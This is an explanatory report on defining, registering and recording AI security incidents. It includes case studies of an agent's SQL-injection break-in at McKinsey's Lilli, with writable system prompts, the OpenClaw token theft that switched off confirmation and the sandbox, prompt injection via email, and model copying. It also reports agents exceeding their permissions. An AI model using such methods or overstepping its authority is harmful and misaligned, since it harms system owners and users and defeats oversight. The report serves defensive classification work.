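# Tracking security incidents in machine-learning and generative AI systems

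## Deciding what counts as a security incident

An AI security incident is an event that breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a real AI system, or the limits set on its use. Examples include a thief copying people's conversations with a chatbot, a spammer working out which wordings get past a mail filter, and text hidden in an email making an office assistant send a company's files to a stranger. Governments, companies and volunteers keep registers, which are public or shared collections of incident or vulnerability records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several reasons people consult them: preventing a repeat of past harms, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. All of these uses depend on what a register's keepers choose to include, but according to the same paper,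 no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged as of July 2025.

### What there is to breach

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from data. During training, developers feed examples to a function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm gradually changes the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Afterwards the numbers usually stay fixed, and people or other programs query the model by sending an input and getting an output back. An attacker can interfere at either stage, by tampering with the data before training or by choosing the inputs afterwards.

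A predictive model, such as a spam filter or a face matcher, outputs a label, a score or a forecast. A generative model produces text, images, audio or code, and one that produces text is called a large language model (LLM). Companies that deploy an LLM normally give it standing instructions, called the system prompt. They often also connect it to a document store, and a search step picks passages from the store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An agent is a generative model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending email.

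Security engineers classify breaches by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it. The things that need this protection depend on the kind of system.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
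|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Training records; the model's own numbers | Correct judgments, which doctored inputs or corrupted training data can spoil | The filter or matcher keeps running under a flood of queries |
| Generative model | Users' conversations, the system prompt, stored documents | Answers that follow the operator's instructions and sound documents | The service keeps answering when someone sends very costly requests |
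| Agent | Every mailbox, file and password that its tools can reach | Every record, setting or program that it can change | Every system that it can delete or switch off |

Some events fit none of the three headings. When a user talks a chatbot into producing something its developer told it to refuse (a jailbreak), no data leaks, no record changes and the service stays up. The same is true when an agent runs a harmless command nobody authorised. The definition needs its last clause, about the limits set on a system's use, to cover these events.

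### Incident, vulnerability, demonstration, hazard

Suppose an AI office assistant obeys instructions hidden in the emails it reads. That weakness is a vulnerability from the day the product ships, whether or not anyone exploits it. If researchers send a doctored email to their own test account and the assistant leaks a file they planted there, they have demonstrated the vulnerability. If a criminal does the same to a company and the assistant leaks a real file, the company has had an incident. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, such as the company connecting the unrepaired assistant to its payroll.

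A demonstration against someone's live system is also an incident if it breaches confidentiality. More often, the problem is that records mix demonstrations with incidents without marking which is which. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-built register, for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Twelve entries for 2025 matched. Six concerned individual people, three were composite narratives, and three were reports of demonstrations in which safety testers had drawn out the bad answers themselves.

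Under the editorial guide of the AI Incident Database, an event is an AI incident if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. An AI *issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors record public allegations and do not adjudicate every factual claim. In the post that introduced the issue category, the editors considered a news story about researchers who fooled image classifiers with small changes to a street sign. They ruled it "not an incident" because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability.

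The OECD, the intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, starts from harm that has actually happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health
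- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. The notes broaden the definitions considerably by including misuse, intentional or not, and by counting an organisation's financial losses and damaged reputation as harm to property. Training a model on proprietary information could also count, even before anyone deploys the model.

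The two definitions differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database classifies them as incidents, as does *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, while Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards. Adding up "incidents" across the two registers therefore combines counts of different things. Neither definition mentions confidentiality or depends on whether there was an attacker.

That last omission matters for a security record because three different situations can all count as "AI incidents". Someone may attack an AI system, someone may use a working AI system to attack a person or company, as with a cloned voice on a phone call, or an AI system may fail without any attacker. Read literally, the definitions classify some typical events as follows.

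| Event | Security incident? | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies customers' chats from an AI company | Yes | Incident, once someone alleges harm | Incident, if the theft costs money or breaches privacy law |
| Researchers fool a sign-reading model in a test | No, a demonstration | Issue | Hazard |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and does nothing with the answer | Yes, of its limits on use | Issue at most, unless someone alleges a near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
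| An engineer stops an agent just before it wipes a database | Yes, if the agent had already exceeded its authority | Incident | Hazard |
| A fraudster steals money with a cloned voice | Only if the fraudster got round the voice tool's safeguards | Incident | Incident |
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian, with no attacker | No | Incident | Serious incident |

### Questions to ask of a report

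Someone working from a news story or a company's blog post can come close to a correct label by asking these questions in order.

1. Did something happen to a real system, on a known date? If not, the record describes a vulnerability or a hazard, or a demonstration on a test copy.
2. What did the event breach: confidentiality, integrity, availability or a limit on use? For confidentiality, what could the intruder reach, what did the intruder open, and what did the intruder take away?
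3. Who was behind it, and with whose permission?
4. What part did AI play? It may have been the target, the attacker's tool or the thing that malfunctioned, or it may simply have been running on the same machine.
5. Who vouches for each fact, and what do they stand to gain from it?

### CodeWall and McKinsey

The consultancy McKinsey runs an internal AI platform, Lilli, which its staff use for chat, document analysis and searching the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, an attacking agent built by the security start-up CodeWall broke into it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which programs send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those stored users' search queries in a database. The software checked the contents of each query but inserted the names of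 its data fields directly into the database command. This allowed a form of SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software, in which text from outside runs as part of a command. The agent used error messages to refine its attempts, and after fifteen rounds it received live data, including a real employee's identifier. CodeWall wrote that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database.

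The published totals are 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the firm's research library. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, in 95 configurations. Because the flaw allowed writing to the database, an intruder could have changed what Lilli told every consultant. Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, notes that CodeWall does not claim to have altered any prompt, that nobody has independently verified its figures, and that no source he reviewed reports exploitation by anyone else.

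McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours of learning about it. According to McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. This leaves open whether the agent read employees' account details or search histories, as CodeWall claims. McKinsey did not name the forensics firm or the logs it examined.

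The security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, thinks the vulnerability credible but the scope unproven, because CodeWall did not separate what its agent could reach, what it opened and what it verifiably took. CodeWall published no screenshots or file hashes, and its totals might be row counts inferred from the database's metadata. Kiledjian also doubts that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", since that depends on how the owner has set up logging. Reporting on the files supports his main point. CodeWall lists "728,000 files" among the contents, but the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of file *names*, and quotes a person close to McKinsey as saying that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and were "never at risk". That person is anonymous and hardly neutral, but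 CodeWall's own text also emphasises the filenames and download addresses.

It is less clear whether McKinsey gave permission. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that he considered McKinsey's public disclosure policy (its rules for outsiders who look for flaws) explicit authorisation, and that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the blog post. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not permit anyone to enumerate a production database, and that nobody has confirmed that it covered Lilli. If McKinsey had clearly consented, the agent's reading of the data would have been a commissioned test rather than a breach.

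The register should record the case as a demonstration against a live system through a confirmed vulnerability. If it permits a second label, it should add "security incident: confidentiality, extent unverified, authorisation disputed", because by CodeWall's own account the test returned real employee data. If it permits only one, "demonstration" is the better choice because it shows who did this and why, and keeps a researcher's test out of any count of criminal attacks. Under integrity, the entry should record that prompts were writable and that nobody is known to have changed one. The entry should be dated 28 February, when the agent got in, rather than 9 March, when CodeWall published.

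The attacker used AI to breach an AI system, but Lilli's own model did not cause the breach. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that requires a harmed entity, a harmful event, an implicated AI system and a direct link to that system's behaviour. The taxonomy would probably exclude this case because, with Lilli as the implicated system, the direct link is missing. The AI Incident Database could admit the case as a near harm, and it looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions, unless reading the staff records broke privacy law.

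Retellings of the case have already changed the facts. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says that production data flowed back to the agent and lists the 46.5 million messages as part of that data, though it later reports Kiledjian's objection. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the file records as "728,000 confidential files" and says McKinsey found no client data access "beyond the researcher's test". McKinsey actually claimed that its investigators found no evidence of such access by the researcher or anyone else. Anyone who files the case from a summary like these will record a mass data breach.

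### What a loose definition costs

Mislabelling incidents does more damage in a survey than in a single case, because the survey can combine many respondents' errors into one percentage. In May 2026 the security vendor Check Point released a survey of 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals, which the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders had run earlier in the year. According to Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), 54% of organisations had confirmed at least one "AI-related security incident", 24% suspected one but lacked the monitoring data to confirm it, and 22% knew of none.

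The three most common kinds of incident were these:

- staff using AI tools without approval, or "shadow AI" (41%)
- attackers using AI-generated content, such as phishing messages or deepfakes (37%)
- sensitive data leaking to or through AI services (32%)

A leak is by definition a breach of confidentiality, but unapproved chatbot use and AI-written phishing may not involve a breach. An employee who asks an unapproved chatbot to tidy up a memo has broken the employer's rule, but the chatbot worked as its maker intended, and nothing leaked unless the memo was sensitive. A phishing email written with an LLM is an attack made with AI, but it causes no breach if the recipient deletes it.

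The percentages add up to more than 54, so respondents evidently could pick several kinds. Check Point does not give the overlap, so readers cannot work out how many of the 54% had a breach and how many had only discovered that an employee had a chatbot account. Asked about their most significant incident, 27% of respondents described it as minor, 19% as moderate and 8% as severe. Half of the organisations in the 54% therefore reported nothing worse than a minor incident.

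Other features of the survey could have raised or lowered the figure. The question had no time limit, so an event from years back would count. Only 5% of respondents thought their security tools could reliably tell legitimate AI activity from suspicious activity, so a "confirmed" incident is weak evidence of a real one, and real breaches may just as well have gone unseen. The stated margin of error of three percentage points covers only chance variation in the sample, not these problems. Check Point also sells the kind of protection that the report recommends. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* notes that an "AI incident" might be anything from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot.

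The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported in April 2026 that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. This is similar to Check Point's result, but neither figure confirms the other because the surveys differ in scope. The Alliance's figure covers only agents and a single year, whereas Check Point's covers any generative AI over any period, and its respondents could count a colleague's unapproved chatbot as an incident. The Alliance's research, which the security vendor Zenity commissioned, also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. If both of the Alliance's figures describe the same respondents and the same year, at least 6% of organisations had an agent exceed its permissions and did not call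 it a security incident.

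## The public registers and how entries reach them

Registers of AI incidents and flaws differ mainly in where their entries come from, and this largely determines what each register misses. Some rely on news stories, some on reports from whoever found a software flaw, and some on cases an editor found interesting.

### ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, runs ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both list tactics (the attacker's goal at each stage) and techniques (the methods for reaching it). ATLAS adds case studies that break individual attacks down into techniques.

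According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021. MITRE updated the catalogue irregularly for several years. Its *Updates* (2025), for example, lists no releases between March and October 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE had switched to monthly releases by May 2026.

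The counts below for June 2021 come from MITRE (2021), and those for September 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates*. The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes them from MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, the technique count comes from a copy of MITRE's data file in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), and the case-study count comes from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Techniques, without sub-techniques | Case studies |
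|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 30 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 66 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 84 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 101 | 57 |

Other pages give different numbers. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques in ATLAS because it includes sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of techniques. An unsigned profile, *MITRE Corporation*, describes releases from early 2026 but gives the November 2025 totals as current. Anyone citing a count should name the release and, if possible, take the number from MITRE's data file. This single file contains all the tactics, techniques and case studies, according to the project documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

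ATLAS gained 20 case studies in about its first four years and another 24 in the eight months after September 2025. Attacks may have become more common, and MITRE also had more help. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 20 new case studies to Secure AI, a project MITRE started in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, supported its latest phase. Secure AI also produced the first ATLAS "rapid response report", a quicker kind of investigation for major AI events.

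The case studies in ATLAS include tests as well as crimes. In its fact sheet, MITRE (2023) says that the catalogue draws on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams, people who attack a system to test it. The fact sheet cites a real attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. The opening example from CyberDefenders is a test, although CyberDefenders describes all the case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". In 2020 Microsoft's red team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until the team could build a working copy. The team used the copy to find inputs that the model would misjudge, then got the real model to approve requests that it should have refused. Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use, but the total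 number of case studies still combines tests with crimes.

Contributors can propose case studies through the website, and MITRE decides which to publish. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the site checks each uploaded file against a schema, which defines the format of an entry. This check finds missing fields but cannot detect false claims. The catalogue is also poorly suited to recording failures that involved no attacker, or repeated uses of a technique it already describes.

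### AI Incident Sharing

MITRE also collects reports that it does not publish. In October 2024 it announced AI Incident Sharing, through which anyone can report an attack or accident involving a working AI system (MITRE, 2024). MITRE anonymises the reports and passes the data to a group of trusted recipients. Organisations that submit a report are considered for membership of that group, which gives companies a reason to contribute.

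In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, Christina Liaghati, who managed MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, explained that anonymity lets a company report an incident without damaging its reputation, and that the form has few required fields so that people will complete it. The reports are probably less detailed as a result. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the details most useful to defenders: which AI components, systems and users the incident affected, who attacked, and how the victim found out. The scheme stores reports in a version of STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so that recipients can load them into software they already use.

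It is unclear how much companies use the scheme. MITRE's launch announcement came too early for usage figures. Nineteen months later, Cunningham and Dotter reviewed the wider Secure AI project and counted its new techniques, mitigations and case studies, but they did not say how many incidents had been shared or how many members the trusted group had.

### Registers built from news

The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Users submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors approve them and manually link each one to an incident. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) warn that this work slows the database down and depends on each editor's judgment. They tested software that ranks existing incidents by similarity to a new report, so that an editor would only have to choose from a short list.

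In one example, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One news headline reported that 54 workers were treated, while another reported that 24 were sent to hospital. The database keeps both reports under a single incident, which is why it has far more reports than incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a tracker at MIT that counted 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents in March 2026, about four reports per incident.

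The warehouse accident had no attacker, and many other entries are also unrelated to security. The database's optional classifications include the attacker's intent, which would help someone looking for breaches, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that these classifications are filled in only patchily. So anyone compiling a list of security incidents from the database will have to read the entries.

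The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much more automated. Software gathers news stories, and language models pick out those that seem to describe an incident or a hazard. This covers a wide range of news but lets in many duplicates and general articles. When Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search for chatbot self-harm cases on the monitor, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than one event, only three individual cases remained, half as many as in the AI Incident Database.

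One of the paper's co-authors works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, so the comparison is not fully independent. Outsiders can repeat it, but the monitor allows only 100 results per download, so researchers have to combine several downloads to get a larger sample.

AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is an independent register that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. Its contributors work from press coverage and other public documents. Because it accepts controversies, it can include a dispute about a company's secret use of face recognition even when nobody has identified a breach or an injured person. It is useful for looking up a product's history but poorly suited to counting attacks.

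### Vulnerability databases

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public numbering system for software flaws, which MITRE runs for the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a numbering authority, often the company that makes the product. The authority decides whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, gives it a number and publishes a short description. A company may therefore judge reports about its own products. A CVE number doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so CISA keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

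Disagreement over whether something counts as a flaw can leave users exposed to attack. In 2023 the developers of Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines, disputed that a missing authorisation check in one part of it was a vulnerability. Security scans left it out because of the dispute, according to Colter and colleagues, and attackers used it for seven months to steal data and computing time.

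GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, publishes advisories about open-source packages. Its staff review some, and the rest arrive unreviewed from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. OSV, a database that Google runs, combines GitHub's advisories with those of other open-source communities in a format that lets a program check whether an installed version has a known flaw. Both databases also record malicious packages, which are evidence of an attack, not just a weakness. Neither has a separate category for AI software, so users have to search by package name.

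The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) specialises in AI. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it and takes submissions from contributors. It is a small database, where Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports. AVID covers ethical and performance problems as well as security. One of the reports from 2025, for example, describes a bias that may matter a good deal to a model's users but is not a security flaw. The model judges the mood of a text, and it gives a biased reading of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country's name. Someone had pointed this out in a tweet in March 2022.

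### OWASP's round-ups

Since 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks, has published quarterly round-ups of incidents and exploits involving generative AI. Volunteer editors choose recent cases from public sources, summarise them and match them to the risks on OWASP's list for LLM applications. The round-ups are easy to read and suit training, but they are selective, so a case's absence means very little. They can also list a researcher's demonstration beside a criminal attack.

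### Vendors' trackers

Security companies also publish lists of AI incidents, and they have a commercial interest in making the danger look large. A typical example is PointGuard AI, which sells protection for AI applications and agents. Its *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists 100 entries dated from 5 February to 21 October 2026, each with a severity score, and invites readers to learn how to protect themselves. It gives no rule for what qualifies as an incident.

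Of the eight entries for August 2026, only one describes a breach of a real outside system. During a test, a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's live service. The other seven describe vulnerabilities or demonstrations, with phrases such as "laboratory attacks" and "proof-of-concept chains". The real breach has the lowest severity score of the eight, 6.1, so a reader who sorts the list from most to least severe will find it last. The scores may reflect the damage an attack could do rather than the damage it did.

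The tracker's entry on the McKinsey case presents CodeWall's disputed claim as fact, saying that researchers "accessed millions of internal messages and files". The entry is dated 13 March, which PointGuard treats as the day the case was reported, nearly two weeks after the break-in.

A tracker like this is still useful because it is quick and brings together cases that other registers keep apart. Five of PointGuard's entries concern LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI companies' models. Three of the five describe attacks. In two of these, attackers had slipped malicious code into the software that users install, and in the third they were exploiting a flaw. The other two entries describe flaws without mentioning any exploitation. Someone who runs LiteLLM would want to know about all five.

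### The registers compared

| Register | Run by | What it admits | How entries get in, and who checks them | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | Attack techniques; case studies of real attacks and realistic tests | Contributors propose them; MITRE decides | 101 techniques, 57 case studies (release 2026.05) | Failures without an attacker; repeat attacks |
| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Attacks and accidents involving working AI systems | Anyone reports; MITRE anonymises | No figure in the 2024 launch notice or the 2026 project review | Outsiders cannot see the reports |
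| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Alleged harms and near harms | Users submit reports; editors approve and group them | 1,366 incidents, 5,499 reports (March 2026) | Events without public coverage; patchy security labels |
| OECD monitor | OECD | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software gathers stories; language models filter them | Thousands of entries | Events without press coverage; many duplicates |
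| AIAAIC | Independent project | Incidents and controversies | Contributors write them up from public sources | More than 1,000 entries | Technical detail; no firm line around breaches |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Security, ethical and performance weaknesses | Contributors submit; each entry gets an identifier | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports | Most recent flaws |
| CVE | MITRE, for CISA | Publicly disclosed software flaws | A numbering authority, often the product's maker, decides | Hundreds of thousands, few of them in AI products | In-house systems; whether anyone exploited the flaw |
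| GitHub advisories | GitHub | Flaws and malware in open-source packages | Maintainers submit and GitHub imports; staff review some | Tens of thousands of reviewed advisories | Closed products and online services |
| OSV | Google | Flaws and malware in open-source software | Automatic import; the source databases do the checking | Hundreds of thousands | Closed products and online services |
| OWASP round-ups | OWASP | Notable recent incidents and exploits | Volunteer editors choose from public sources | A short selection per edition | Anything the editors left out |
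| PointGuard tracker | PointGuard AI, a vendor | Breaches, flaws and demonstrations | The company chooses | 100 entries (February to October 2026) | No stated rule for admission |

### Biases that come from the sources

A news-based register can include only published incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that such registers favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harms. The bias is stronger for security incidents, because a competent thief tries not to be noticed and a company that blocks an attack has little reason to announce it. A chatbot that insults a customer may therefore get more news coverage than a quiet theft of thousands of conversations.

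Vulnerability databases favour software that customers install and update themselves, because those customers need a CVE number to look up which versions to replace. McKinsey's Lilli had an ordinary database flaw, but nobody outside McKinsey had a copy to patch, so the flaw would not normally receive a CVE number. Hosted AI services raise a similar problem, because the supplier can fix a flaw centrally, as Microsoft did with several of the Azure flaws on PointGuard's list, and decide how much to publish.

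Some attacks do not depend on a faulty version of the software. In its entry for 12 February 2026, PointGuard says that Google blocked an attempt to use more than 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model. The attackers were using the model much as a customer would, but for a different purpose, so a database of software flaws has no obvious place for the incident.

Confidential schemes could fill some of these gaps, since a company may tell MITRE about a breach that it would never admit in public. But outsiders cannot check whether members report their worst incidents or only the harmless ones. Anonymising a report also removes the details needed to match it with a public case, so even the trusted recipients might count one breach twice, once from MITRE's data and once from the news.

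The public registers also copy from one another. The MIT tracker reprocesses the AI Incident Database, OSV republishes GitHub's advisories, and PointGuard writes up CVE entries. An event that appears in three registers may still come from a single blog post, so it is best to trace each entry to its original source before treating multiple entries as confirmation.

### Which register to consult

- **Does the software we run have a known flaw?** Search OSV or GitHub's advisories for open-source packages, and the CVE list for commercial products. For a hosted service, read the supplier's own security notices as well.
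- **Has anyone exploited that flaw?** Start with CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw's absence from the list does not show that it is safe, because CISA needs evidence of exploitation before it adds one.
- **How does this kind of attack work?** Use ATLAS, and read the case study itself to see whether it describes a crime or a test.
- **What happened in a well-known case?** The AI Incident Database gathers the press reports in one place. Statements from the victim and the attacker are usually better evidence, and a good entry will lead to them.
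- **What AI harms has the press covered recently?** The OECD monitor has the widest reach, but its results need to have duplicates removed. AIAAIC is better for disputes that never became a single event.
- **What has happened in the past few weeks?** A vendor's tracker will probably have it first, and OWASP's next round-up may explain it better. Treat both as leads to follow up.
- **How often do these attacks succeed?** None of the registers can settle this, because they do not record how many attacks failed or how many systems were exposed to them.

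## Writing and classifying a record

A record of an AI security incident should let someone who wasn't involved understand what happened and judge how credible the account is. News stories seldom contain all the information needed for this, so whoever writes the record needs a fixed list of questions to answer.

In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) designed a form for reporting incidents. They asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain, then compared the answers with existing databases and with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside their models. The form has 30 fields, all optional. They concede that so many questions may look like a bureaucratic burden, and describe the form as an ideal rather than a minimum.

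A flaw in the personal agent OpenClaw is a good test of the form because two research teams, several vulnerability databases and MITRE all described the flaw in early 2026.

### The one-click flaw in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, files and online accounts. A background program called the gateway does the agent's work, and the user controls the gateway through a web page. The page identifies itself to the gateway by sending a token, a secret string that works like a password.

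Before version 2026.1.29, a link could set which gateway this page connected to. The page connected as soon as it loaded, without checking the address, and sent the token along, as OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, explained in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Anyone who clicked a link containing the address of an attacker's server therefore sent the token to the attacker.

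*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, from the security company depthfirst, describes how a researcher there extended this theft into a one-click takeover of the whole machine. At first the stolen token worked only against installations that the attacker could reach from outside, and it did not bypass OpenClaw's safeguards. The researcher overcame the first limit by going through the victim's own browser. According to an advisory from the software company GitLab, the attack works even where the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The attacker could then change the agent's settings so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation and ran commands outside its sandbox, the restricted area meant to keep it away from the rest of the computer. None of these steps required deceiving the language model.

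### What happened, and when

The form's "materialization status" field distinguishes a flaw that researchers found by testing from one that someone exploited in a breach. This field is important because Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident broadly enough to include potential compromises. A register that used their definition and left the field blank would count depthfirst's test as an attack. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition, limited to identified harm, may be better in the long run.

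The form has only one date field, which accepts an interval or "unknown", but the OpenClaw case needs several dates. The fixed version came out on 30 January 2026, and MITRE published the CVE entry on 1 February, the date it also gives its ATLAS case study. Neither date is when the researcher first made the attack work. A record with a single date should at least state what the date refers to, and a better record has separate dates for the event, its discovery, the fix and publication. The intervals between them show how long people were at risk. Here, anyone who installed the fix immediately was protected from the attack two days before the CVE entry appeared.

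### The system and its version

Eleven fields describe the target. They cover the model's type, exact version, life-cycle stage and intended use, and how people were using it at the time if that differed. They also cover any data, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that its developers took from elsewhere and, for a generative model, the system prompt.

The exact version matters because an attack that works on one version may fail on the next. The two fields on use distinguish a system that malfunctioned from one used for a purpose it wasn't built for, such as an air-fare chatbot consulted for legal advice. The fields on parts taken from other sources help identify who else is at risk, since any model trained on the same corrupted dataset may have the same weakness.

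Companies will often refuse to publish weights or prompts. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that they instead give an exact version number, which identifies a model without revealing its weights, or let a trusted third party hold the details.

Most of these fields are little help with OpenClaw. The flaw was in its web page, so the relevant version is that of the OpenClaw software. The paper acknowledges that its form does not yet handle agents or systems built from several components, and suggests filling in the system fields once for each AI system involved as a stopgap. For an agent, it would be more useful to add fields for the product's version, the tools and accounts the agent can reach, and the actions that need a user's approval.

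The record should also list a product's other names. OpenClaw was formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the CVE entry still lists the affected package as "clawdbot". A search for one name will therefore miss some of the reports.

### The attacker's access and aim

The access fields describe what an attacker could reach before the attack began. In the OpenClaw case, the attacker needed no account or password but did need the user to click a link. This detail shows defenders which restriction would have stopped the attack. The root-cause field also helps defenders by recording a cause that a programmer can fix, such as "the page trusted an address supplied in a link", rather than an effect such as "data theft".

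The form has a "malicious intent" field to separate attacks from accidents. One of its examples of an accident involves a user who did not know that a medical model had not been trained on a particular disease. Researchers attack on purpose but without malice, so it is better to describe the attacker's aim in words. The form also has no field for the attacker's identity. Its creators think this would be very useful in the long run, and anyone recording crimes will want it now.

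Two further fields cover defences. In the paper's example, developers had trained a model to withstand one kind of small change to its inputs, and the attacker used another kind. The defence was working but did not apply to this attack, which calls for a different remedy than a broken defence would. OpenClaw had a sandbox and a confirmation step, and both failed because whoever held the token could also change the settings that controlled them.

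### The effect

The form describes an incident's effect with fields for the harm, the breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, any broken regulation, and whether other AI systems could suffer the same attack. When three of the authors tried the form on incidents from existing databases, they mostly agreed, but disagreed about harm and the risk to other systems. Two of the three knew much less than the third about classifying harm. A register that uses these fields will need written guidance for its staff.

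A record should also separate possible effects from actual ones. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, with a high possible impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. That score describes what an attacker could do rather than damage done, and there is no known damage in this case.

### How it came to light, and who vouches for it

The form has no field for how the incident was detected, although Colter and colleagues count this among the details most useful to defenders. Catching an intruder through an alarm shows the owner that the alarm works, while an owner who learned of a theft only when a stranger posted the files may have missed earlier thefts.

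There is no proper place for sources either, apart from links to related incidents and a comments box. Each important fact needs its own source, because a single page may be first-hand on one point and copied on another. For example, The Hacker News and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) both give a severity score of 8.8, but both repeat MITRE's score rather than assess the severity independently. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the National Vulnerability Database, shows no assessment by NIST itself.

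Copied pages can also introduce errors. OpenCVE displays "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided" below a description that makes clear version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw. The message presumably appears because a database field is empty.

For the same reason, whoever writes the record should enter "unknown" or "none" rather than leave a field blank. A blank under "harm" could mean that investigators found no harm or that nobody investigated.

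### Whether anyone exploited the flaw

On 3 February 2026, CISA rated exploitation of the flaw as "poc", for proof of concept, in an assessment attached to MITRE's CVE entry, meaning that a public demonstration existed. CISA did not choose the higher value on its scale, which is for active exploitation. In May, the flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to OpenCVE. None of this proves that nobody used the flaw, since the owner of a hijacked personal computer may never notice.

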